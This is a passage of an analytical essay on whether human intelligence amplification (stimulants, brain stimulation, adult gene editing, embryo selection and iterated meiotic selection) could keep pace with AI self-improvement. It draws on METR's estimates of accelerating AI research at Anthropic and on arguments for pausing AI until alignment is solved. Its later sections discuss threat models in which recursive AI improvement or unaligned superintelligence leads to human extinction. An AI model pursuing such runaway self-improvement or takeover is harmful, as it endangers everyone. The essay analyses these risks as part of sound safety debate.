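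The researchers would then switch the device off. If the patients kept the gain, their brains had learned something from using the implant; otherwise the result would be augmentation, though the patients would be harder to separate from their tool than Otto is from his notebook. The best evidence that an implant had improved the person would be a better score with a device that only carried signals between two regions of her own brain, because such a device could not have supplied the answers.

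## What could drugs, gene editing and embryo selection add?

Some of the strongest advocates of human intelligence amplification expect little from tools or training. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen dismisses brain training, memory techniques, note-taking software, language models and today's implants as far too weak. He wants to create many people 7 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and thinks the way to do it is to give children genomes with unusually many genetic variants associated with high IQ.

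The evidence on tools and training gives him some support, and biological methods might change the brain more deeply. Drugs, electrical stimulation and adult gene editing would act on people alive today, but embryo selection can only affect people not yet born.

### Why hasn't evolution already done it?

If a simple change could make everyone smarter without any drawbacks, it would probably have spread through the population long ago. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed the rule that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse, and then a man, temporarily brilliant. Yudkowsky compared the rule to Murphy's law, which has many exceptions but which every engineer should know.

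His own proposal was to accept this trade-off and stimulate part of a child's brain so that it would draw neurons away from other parts. This might produce someone with one extraordinary ability and several weak ones, which would be a disadvantage on the savannah but perhaps useful to science. The idea was speculative, and the ethical problems are obvious.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest asking, for any proposed enhancement, why people haven't already evolved it. One good answer is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in a newborn. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal to a hunter-gatherer, but most people in rich countries could easily eat enough to supply one. Caesarean sections have also relaxed the limit that the width of the birth canal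 set on the size of a baby's head.

Another good answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, while someone might happily have fewer children in exchange for better ideas. People can also use materials that organisms never evolved to make, such as metal wires.

Benson-Tilsen adds that people could select for intelligence much more strongly than nature does. New mutations keep appearing, and natural selection is slow to remove the slightly harmful ones. A genetic method could collect helpful variants that already exist in healthy people, without redesigning the brain. Algernon's law is therefore a weaker objection to genetic selection than to a pill that raises the level of some brain chemical, which the body could presumably have made more of itself. Bostrom and Sandberg are also wary of drugs that replace sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully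 understands its other functions.

### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Students and office workers sometimes take prescription stimulants to think better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine in healthy participants who had slept normally.

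Other researchers have tried to speed up learning by running a weak electric current through people's scalps while they train. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 randomised trials that compared real stimulation with sham stimulation.

| Treatment | What researchers tested | Gain over placebo or sham, in SDs |
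|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | All tasks | 0.12 |
| Modafinil | Updating items in memory | 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | All tasks | 0.21 |
| Methylphenidate | Recall | 0.43 |
| d-Amphetamine | All tasks | No effect found |
| Stimulation with training | The trained task | 0.42 |
| Stimulation with training | Other working-memory tasks | 0.13 (not significant) |

A gain of 0.21 SDs means the average person on methylphenidate would do better than about 58 per cent of people on a placebo. The studies measured performance on particular tasks while the drug was active, so they don't show a rise in IQ. The drugs are closer to augmentation than to enhancement, because nothing in these studies suggests the benefit lasts after the drug wears off. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites a much larger estimate for methylphenidate, 1.4 SDs, but concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise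 or computer training.

Most of the tasks in this research are short and simple. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people a harder one. Each item on a screen had a weight and a value, and participants had to pack a bag with the most valuable combination it could carry. Each person did the task on four days, at least a week apart, once on each of the three drugs and once on a placebo.

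Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. People on the drugs put in more effort but packed slightly less valuable bags on average. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds to each attempt, and participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also started from a more random selection of items. Those who were most efficient on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, which suggests the drugs may not help the best researchers. But participants took a single, fairly high dose, so regular users might respond differently.

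Electrical stimulation looks little better. When it was combined with training, its effect on untrained tasks was small and may be zero, and those tasks tested working memory, not general intelligence. Wang and colleagues judged only one of the 40 sets of results to be at low risk of bias. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation*, a 2024 analysis of single sessions without a training course, looked for the brain areas where current strength best predicted the benefit. Even in those areas, current strength explained only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the variance.

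### Editing or copying an adult brain

In 2023 a writer who posts as GeneSmith proposed a much bigger intervention in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*. Doctors would send gene-editing molecules into an adult's brain, where they would change many variants in each cell to the versions associated with higher IQ. The molecules would probably travel through the bloodstream inside modified viruses or tiny droplets of fat.

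One difficulty is that each variant has only a small effect, so a large gain would require many edits. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would require 75 edits in each of billions of cells. If each edit also had a 1 per cent chance of damaging the cell, fewer than half the cells would get through all 75 unharmed.

Getting the editor into enough brain cells may be even harder. The walls of the brain's blood vessels keep out most large particles, and the immune system may attack those that get through. One reader thought the idea might eventually work but guessed that convincing evidence in mice alone would take 10 to 20 years and perhaps $5–10 million, and worried that this was too optimistic. Another thought researchers should first show that they can edit many genes accurately in a live animal and that edited embryos grow up to be more intelligent.

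The edits might also come too late, because many of the variants probably affect intelligence by guiding brain growth, and an adult's brain has already grown. A third reader guessed that perhaps 1 to 20 per cent of the effect would remain. If so, edits that would add 50 IQ points in an embryo would add 0.5 to 10 points in an adult. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is far higher, at 2 or 3 SDs (30 to 45 points), although he also expects the effect to be much weaker than in an embryo. Neither figure comes from an experiment. Measuring how much an edited gene changes learning in adult animals would help narrow the range.

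Benson-Tilsen lists two other ideas for adults. Surgeons could transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, about 0.1 per cent of the number already in the brain. But nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality, and badly connected neurons could do more harm than having too few. The second idea is a drug that might switch on the chemical signals that make children such good learners. Adults might be unable to learn like children again, however, if their brains have permanently lost the necessary connections.

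In brain emulation, researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, then look for ways to make the simulation think better. They wouldn't have to work on living tissue, and they could copy the simulation, speed it up, test changes on the copies and make it larger than a skull would allow. But neural processes that take more than about five seconds are important for thinking, and little is known about them. Mistakes in the simulation could also change the person's values. Even a partial success might teach AI developers how to build artificial general intelligence. If fast copies of a person began designing better copies, the result would be an AI-led takeoff, even though it started from a human mind.

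### How much does choosing an embryo gain?

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can then read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction of IQ that adds up the small effects of many variants. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the average gain is:

expected gain = expected best of n × accuracy of the score × spread among siblings

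With ten embryos, the highest score is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean of the ten. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35. Because siblings inherit their genes from the same two parents, the SD of their scores is only about 0.71 times that of unrelated people. Multiplying the three numbers gives an average gain of 0.38 SDs, or 5.7 IQ points.

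This is probably too high, because the 12 per cent comes from comparisons between unrelated people. Parents with high scores may also give their children more books and better schools, so some of the score's predictive power may come from upbringing rather than the child's own genes. Embryos from the same parents would grow up in the same home, so only the direct effect of the genes can make one cleverer than another. In a study of British twins, Saskia Selzam and colleagues (2019) found that polygenic scores predicted cognitive differences between families about 60 per cent more strongly than differences within them. The right-hand column shows the gain reduced accordingly.

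| Embryos to choose from | Gain, using accuracy among unrelated people | Gain, using accuracy within families |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 5.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 9.3 points | 5.8 points |

Many couples have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and the one they choose may not lead to a birth. Having many more embryos would help little, because the best of 100 is usually not far ahead of the best of ten. The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European volunteers in the original studies.

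Any one family may gain much less than the average. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) tested the method on height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the family average in 5.

Repeating the selection every generation would be slow. At 5.7 points every 25 years, IQ would rise by about 2.3 points a decade, compared with three for the Flynn effect. For strong amplification, researchers would have to fit many rounds of selection into one generation.

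### Selecting many times before a birth

Selecting individual chromosomes instead of whole embryos could add more. The better of two embryos is on average 0.56 sibling SDs above their mean. If a laboratory could put the better version of each of the 46 chromosomes into one cell, it would get 46 separate gains. If every chromosome mattered equally, each would have an SD of 1/√46 of a sibling SD, so the gains would total 0.56 × √46, or 3.8 sibling SDs. Using the score's accuracy among unrelated people, that is about 14 IQ points, compared with 2 for choosing the better embryo.

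Iterated meiotic selection would go further. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and puts half of the DNA into each sperm or egg. A laboratory would make cultured cells undergo meiosis, pick the resulting cells with the best scores, combine them in pairs and repeat the process. Each round would be equivalent to a human generation, without anyone being born. Biologists would first have to learn to induce meiosis in cells that they can keep growing. Benson-Tilsen estimates that the method could then raise the score by more than 10 SDs in a few months, for very roughly $100,000, compared with about 1.1 SDs from choosing the best of ten embryos.

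With an accuracy of about a third, a score 10 SDs higher should mean an IQ about 3.3 SDs higher, or 50 points. If the within-family accuracy is the right one, the gain falls to about 31 points. Even 50 points is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SDs, or 105 points. To reach that target, a child of average parents would need a score about 21 SDs above the mean, though the child of two exceptionally able parents would need less. No one in the studies behind these scores had one anywhere near that high. Variants that each help a little in ordinary people might do nothing, or cause harm, when thousands of them occur together.

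Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of a cell that will become one, so the child's own children could inherit the changes. *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016) notes that editing could work on a single embryo, whereas selection requires several to compare. But editing requires better knowledge of the genes. A variant may predict high IQ only because people usually inherit it together with a neighbouring variant that actually raises IQ. Parents who select an embryo with that stretch of DNA get both variants, but editing only the first would have no effect on IQ.

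The biggest unsolved problem is the epigenetic state of the cell, the chemical marks on its DNA that help control which genes are active. Sperm and eggs acquire special marks as they form, and for some genes only the mother's or only the father's copy should be active. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks even if its genome is perfect, and an embryo made from it could die or the child could be seriously ill. Biologists don't fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs or how to put them in place. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. He suggests that using chromosomes from natural sperm and eggs, which already have the right marks, might avoid the problem.

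Making human eggs from skin cells still has far to go. In 2025, researchers in Oregon made 82 eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and making the nuclei discard half their chromosomes. Most of the eggs stopped developing soon after fertilisation, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

### What can parents do in 2026?

Parents in the United States can already pay to have their embryos ranked by predicted IQ. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, and that its staff claimed an average gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten. That is close to the 5.7 points above, so unless the company has a better score than the public one, its claim may depend on an accuracy that doesn't hold within families. By 2025 two other American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were also offering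 IQ predictions. The first babies from embryos that had undergone polygenic screening were born around 2020, so nobody can yet have measured the gain in adults.

Benson-Tilsen considers embryo selection the first real method of weak amplification, but says it has spread rather slowly because it is expensive and parents can't easily see the benefit to intelligence. He thinks its use has grown mainly because it can also lower the risk of disease. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, so they can't select embryos for IQ.

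The law is much stricter about editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly passed a budget clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A start-up called Preventive nevertheless raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease.

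Less money goes to increasing intelligence itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for work on the long-term future, planned to spend $2–4 million in 2026 on all kinds of human self-enhancement and empowerment.

### Choosing for someone else

Embryo selection doesn't make the parents any cleverer, so it isn't self-improvement in the way that taking a drug or practising a skill is. The parents choose for a child who can't consent and who may grow up with no interest in improving minds. Embryo selection could therefore be part of a human intelligence explosion only if enough of the children chose to work on enhancement.

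The delay is also longer than the roughly twenty years a child needs to grow up. Someone conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047 or 2048, and might need another eight years of training to reach the frontier of a scientific field. Iterated selection would shorten the laboratory stage from generations to months, but wouldn't make the children grow up faster.

### Should researchers look for small gains first?

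Small gains seem easier to find than large ones. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview argued that nobody needs a method that adds 7 SDs, because if researchers could raise average IQ by 2 SDs, many more clever people would work on enhancement and might find the remaining gains.

Benson-Tilsen replied that most of the easy ways to do this take a generation. Even an adult who suddenly became 2 SDs smarter might need ten years to learn a new field before she could contribute to the next step. He also doubts that small gains add up. A stimulant may help a tired person, but beyond some point taking more makes her worse. Very different methods might combine better, though researchers would have to develop each one separately. Weak methods are also hard to test, because people get better at IQ tests with practice.

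His strongest argument is about the number of exceptional people. If 10 per cent of the population used a method that added half an SD to their intelligence, people with an IQ above 160 would become about seven times as common among the users and about 1.6 times as common overall. If only 1 per cent used a method that added 3 SDs, the number of people above 160 would rise about fifty-fold. The second increase is roughly 80 times the first, so the weaker method would have to be 80 times as likely to succeed to be an equally good bet. It might be, because nobody has a working method that adds 3 SDs, while embryo selection may already come close to adding half an SD in some cases. The comparison also ignores the benefits of making people below the 160 threshold a little more able.

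Benson-Tilsen accepts that weak methods for adults have one real advantage, in that enhancement researchers could use them on themselves. Whether that justifies the effort depends partly on how many researchers there are. If one member of a team of five leaves to look for small gains, the other four must become 25 per cent more productive to make up for the loss, and no drug in Roberts and colleagues' review seems likely to achieve that. In a team of sixteen, the other fifteen would need to improve by less than 7 per cent, and Benson-Tilsen agrees that it might be worth having one person try in a team of around that size.

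## Could human improvement keep pace with machines?

A child conceived now with the help of embryo selection could join a research team in about 29 years. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not yet released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

In Ord's examples, a round of machine improvement can take seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for finding a better way to train one, or decades for developing a new method of printing chips. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Quick improvements in people are limited in the same way. A student can learn self-testing in an afternoon, but it improves only her memory for what she studies.

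### How do the two processes differ?

| Feature | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round | Months for a new model | A year or two to test a learning method, 25 years or more for a generation |
| Copying a success | Exact copies, with everything the system has learned | Each person has to learn it again |
| Access to the workings | Engineers can read and change every number | Scientists can observe and change very little |
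| Experiment and reversal | Test many versions and delete the failures | One brain each, and many changes are permanent |
| Adding hardware | More and faster chips | Only outside the skull, apart from implants |
| Starting point | Uneven abilities, weak at judgment | A general mind that already works |
| Values | Developers have to instil them | People already have them |

The ability to copy machines may matter as much as speed. A company that trained a machine as able as a human genius could run as many copies as its computers could hold, while a programme that produced a human genius would have only one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add in *From AGI to ASI* that identical copies can pool what they learn directly, without explaining it to one another.

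The number of machine workers can grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that models of a given ability become about 10 times cheaper to run each year, and that the computing power companies have for running them grows about 2.5-fold each year. Together, these trends allow companies to run 25 times as many copies a year later. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take 82 years to grow 25-fold. The comparison matters only once machines can do a large share of researchers' work, and it assumes that the trends continue until then.

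Engineers can read every number in an AI model, but this helps them less than it might seem to, because they usually don't know what the numbers mean. In *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a Nautilus essay from around 2015, the physicist Stephen Hsu called AI research largely a "black art" and found it hard to imagine systematic progress without deeper understanding. Developers have made enormous progress since then, mostly without that understanding, because they can try a change and keep it if it works. Hsu also expected ethics to eventually limit this freedom to experiment, since restarting a machine with memories and feelings might be objectionable in a way that restarting an operating system is not.

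People's main advantage is that they already have general minds. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that AI systems still relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes were real progress. The limits on human communication may also have helped. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people have to build compact models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they know. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may never need such models. But AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some of our abstractions, so the advantage may not last.

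People also start with values, whereas developers have to give a machine its values and check that they succeeded. A woman whose memory improved by 10% would presumably still care about her friends.

### Ten years of 10 per cent gains

Suppose every round of improvement adds 10 per cent. The table shows ability after ten years, starting from 1, under three assumptions about later gains.

| Length of a round | Rounds completed | Each gain is 10% of the current level | Each gain is 10% of the starting level | Each gain is nine-tenths of the last |
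|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 60 | 304 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Half a year | 20 | 6.7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 25 years | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If gains compound, two-month rounds lead to about 45 times as much ability as half-year rounds. If gains shrink by a tenth each round, the difference almost disappears because both approach the same limit. So short rounds are an overwhelming advantage only if later rounds remain as productive as earlier ones.

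Nobody has shown that a general improvement in human thinking makes the next one easier to find. Steve Faloon's memory system built on itself, but only for remembering digits. There is at least some evidence that improvements in machines compound, though it covers only a short period.

If gains compound, even a large head start wouldn't last long. Machines that improved by 10% every two months would take about six years to overtake people who started ten times as able but improved by 10% every six months. A programme with one generation every 25 years would need a 117-fold gain from its first generation to match what the six-month rounds achieve in that time.

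Money can't fully make up for long rounds. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the help that each improvement gives to later research by the added difficulty of that research. The result, R, works like the return on reinvestment, so gains compound if it is above 1. More researchers or computers can speed up the process, but however many there are, the fastest rate at which gains can compound is

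ln R / τ

where τ is the length of a development cycle. If R is 1.1 and a cycle takes two months, gains can grow by up to 77 per cent a year. If R is 2 and a cycle takes 25 years, they can grow by at most 2.8 per cent a year, however much a government spends.

### How fast is AI improving?

The non-profit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives models and people the same computer-based tasks and defines a task's length as the time people take to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80 per cent of the time in a stricter version.

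In November 2025, METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a leading OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that a year later GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year. The rise from 2.7 hours to 40 is closer to fifteenfold, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR changed its tasks in between, and the old set went up to only 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

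A long horizon isn't the same as high intelligence. Ord compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning.

AI models did much worse on the parts of METR's new tests that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on programming and mathematics by automatically rewarding right answers, but they can't easily do that for choosing a research direction, since it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.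 Slow feedback also makes this kind of judgment hard to teach to people, though some people already have it.

Performance at real work may also be growing more slowly than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines OpenAI data on the research tasks its models complete inside the company. The length of tasks the models completed at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's measurements had implied. This is probably better evidence of AI's usefulness in research than any test with clear-cut answers, but the data cover only four months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

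### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its internal data and staff. After eleven weeks, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Other estimates vary widely. In a public report in August, Anthropic claimed that AI had greatly sped up its research, but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. The table adds figures from the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is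 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
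| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The unreleased models make a large difference. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The score METR tracked also measures performance on tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, too.

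METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it is very unsure. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. Even if that estimate were right, the company as a whole might progress only twice as fast. The engineer in the earlier example, who spends half her time deciding what to test, would get only 1.8 times as much done if AI sped up the rest of her work 12 times.

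Fast progress doesn't prove that AI development has started to sustain itself, because companies have also been adding computing power and staff. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but steady growth still contributes to progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating if outside inputs such as computing power and staff stopped growing. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

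Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 per cent, three-fifths of what is needed. So in September 2026, AI progress did not yet seem to be self-sustaining. But the estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and they think the figure has been rising. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That makes a further rise more plausible, though METR's assessment doesn't measure the same thing.

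OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028, though it may miss that date. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Still, nobody working on human improvement can report a comparable acceleration or even reliably measure their own progress.

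### Could AI speed up human enhancement?

Some people think the fastest way to make humans smarter is to let AI do the research. Others reply that researchers probably don't need AI for this and should start now, since people will have to do much of the work anyway. The two views are compatible, because people could begin the slow experiments today and use better AI when it arrives.

AI would speed up some steps much more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to accelerate research most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as computational biology, and less where experiments are slow, as in drug development. Suppose embryo editing needs ten years of laboratory work, followed by 29 years for the first children to be born, grow up and finish their training. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 39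 years to 30. AI could shorten the wait more for methods that adults can learn, because it could help design and teach the lessons.

Hsu expected smarter people and smarter machines to advance together. Smarter people would invent better machine-learning methods, and those methods would help find the genetic variants that affect intelligence, leading to still smarter people. He thought that improving thousands of variants at once might raise intelligence by very roughly 100 standard deviations. That figure assumes that the variants' small effects keep adding up at levels of intelligence far beyond that of any human who has ever lived.

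He also expected predictions of complex traits to improve suddenly once researchers had data on about a million genomes. Geneticists have since studied more than a million people to find variants linked to years of schooling. But far fewer people in such studies have taken intelligence tests, and the IQ score described in the last section explains only 12 per cent of the variation.

Burtsev's model offers some support for the idea that people and machines could help each other improve. He shows that research groups that exchange improvements can sustain progress that none could sustain alone. The same mathematics could apply to people and machines. Suppose each gain in human ability leads to 0.7 times as much further gain in people and 0.4 times as much in machines, while each gain in machines leads to 0.7 times as much in machines and 0.4 times as much in people. Neither process would last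 by itself, but together each gain would lead to 1.1 times as much in the next round.

Human and machine improvement would run at very different speeds. In the time it took the first children of a genetic programme to grow up, machines could go through more than a hundred two-month rounds of improvement. If further rounds required help from those children, machine progress would be held up until they were adults; otherwise, they would grow up much too late to make a difference. When Hsu wrote his essay, a survey of experts had put human-level machines at around 2050, which left more time for human enhancement. Even he thought that machines might eventually surpass enhanced people, and that ordinary people would lose track of the most important developments.

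### Would bottlenecks give people more time?

AI progress could still slow down by itself. Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks, including human judgment, data, and computing power for experiments. Electricity and money could also run short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the electricity supply. Even so, it projects that effective computing power for training, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, will grow about fivefold a year over the next decade. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind several times and wasn't confident.

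A bottleneck in machine improvement would have to be severe for the slowest human methods to keep pace. A two-month round of machine improvement would have to take 150 times as long to match a 25-year human generation.

Existing AI would also keep getting cheaper even if its abilities stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. People would be competing with AI that was no more capable than today's, but that almost anyone could afford to run.

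### How long a slowdown would people need?

Governments and companies could also agree to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

Any agreement would need a measure of progress that rivals could check. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published figures on how well its models learn to predict text and proposed using them to set the pace. But companies have reasons to hide the most useful information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report, arguing in part that revealing what drives the acceleration could help others go faster.

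The table gives rough estimates of how long each method would need before the people it improved could help with the next round. The estimates combine figures from earlier sections with guesses about the length of human trials and laboratory work.

| Method | Time needed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | 1–2 years | Teaching one method and testing whether it speeds up learning the next |
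| AI tutors | 1–2 years | Building a tutor and running a long trial |
| Brain implants | 20 years or more | Ten doublings in the number of connections, if each takes two years |
| Gene editing in adults | 20–40 years | 10–20 years for evidence in mice, perhaps 10 for human trials, and up to 10 for learning a new field |
| Embryo selection | About 29 years | Pregnancy, childhood and training |
| Embryo editing or iterated selection | About 39 years | The same, after perhaps 10 years of laboratory work |

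These times are for one round of improvement, and an explosion would need many. A slowdown in AI development would hold back new AI tutors, though engineers could still build better lessons around existing models. Gene editing and implants would lose some help from AI but could otherwise continue as before.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after November 2026. For children conceived now to finish their training by the time that system arrived, AI progress would have to be about 22 times slower. Amodei wants a slowdown so that safety measures can catch up, which might take far less time than raising and training those children. A two-year slowdown would be long enough to test whether learning one method of thinking helps people learn the next, but a child conceived at the start of it would be about 15 months old at the end.

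## Would enhanced people make the future safer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a pause in AI development much longer than two years. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone unless its makers had first solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. A pause would give people time to become better at solving that problem, though it wouldn't solve it. In an online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they call enhancement the most promising use of that time they currently know of.

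### Halt AI first, then enhance

Yudkowsky was already recommending this order in 2023. In March he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs in Time magazine, and in April he wrote on Twitter about what might come after a halt. tsvibt (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) understands the plan as first delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if the delay isn't stable, and then having very smart people use the time to solve alignment.

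Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Many alchemists similarly believed, sincerely, that they were close to turning lead into gold. Nuclear physicists can do it, by knocking particles out of lead atoms. Knowing how to do something ought to feel different from only believing you know, but the alchemists were reliably fooled. Scientists usually survive such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them. With a superintelligence, there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake.

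Some AI researchers hope to hand the problem to AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. They would rather rely on people a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. People smarter than him might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

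This seems to be the weakest part of the case. Isaac Newton, one of the ablest people who ever lived, spent decades on alchemy. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on cognitive tests were at least as likely to believe they were less biased than other people. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they mean people more intelligent than any of these, but nobody has evidence about such people. Judging one's own ideas well may also depend on something other than intelligence. Less than an hour of training in probability made forecasters more accurate without making them more intelligent.

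Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want people to explore other options too. They are more confident that a halt to AI development must come first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and couldn't win a race against AI companies. If children conceived at the start of a halt needed 29 years to grow up and train, and then 20 years to solve the problem, the halt would have to last about half a century. A method that worked on adults could shorten this considerably, but nobody has one that is strong enough.

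### Why more intelligence might help

Benson-Tilsen has written two essays on whether human intelligence amplification would make AI more or less likely to kill everyone. The first argues that it would help. The second, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), lists every reason he could think of that it might do harm. Some of these reasons worry him, but there are several he doesn't believe as stated. He considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, available to anyone who wants them, and assumes that AGI would kill everyone if someone built it before solving alignment.

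In the first essay he gives some weight to the opinion of Yudkowsky and others he trusts, which will persuade only readers who also trust them. He then applies the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest possible, so raising it would probably help. The second essay makes a good reply, which is that laws, schools and governments have adapted to people as they are now, and a sudden change in either direction could make them work worse. This reply is much stronger against a rapid gain of 50 IQ points than against a slow gain of five.

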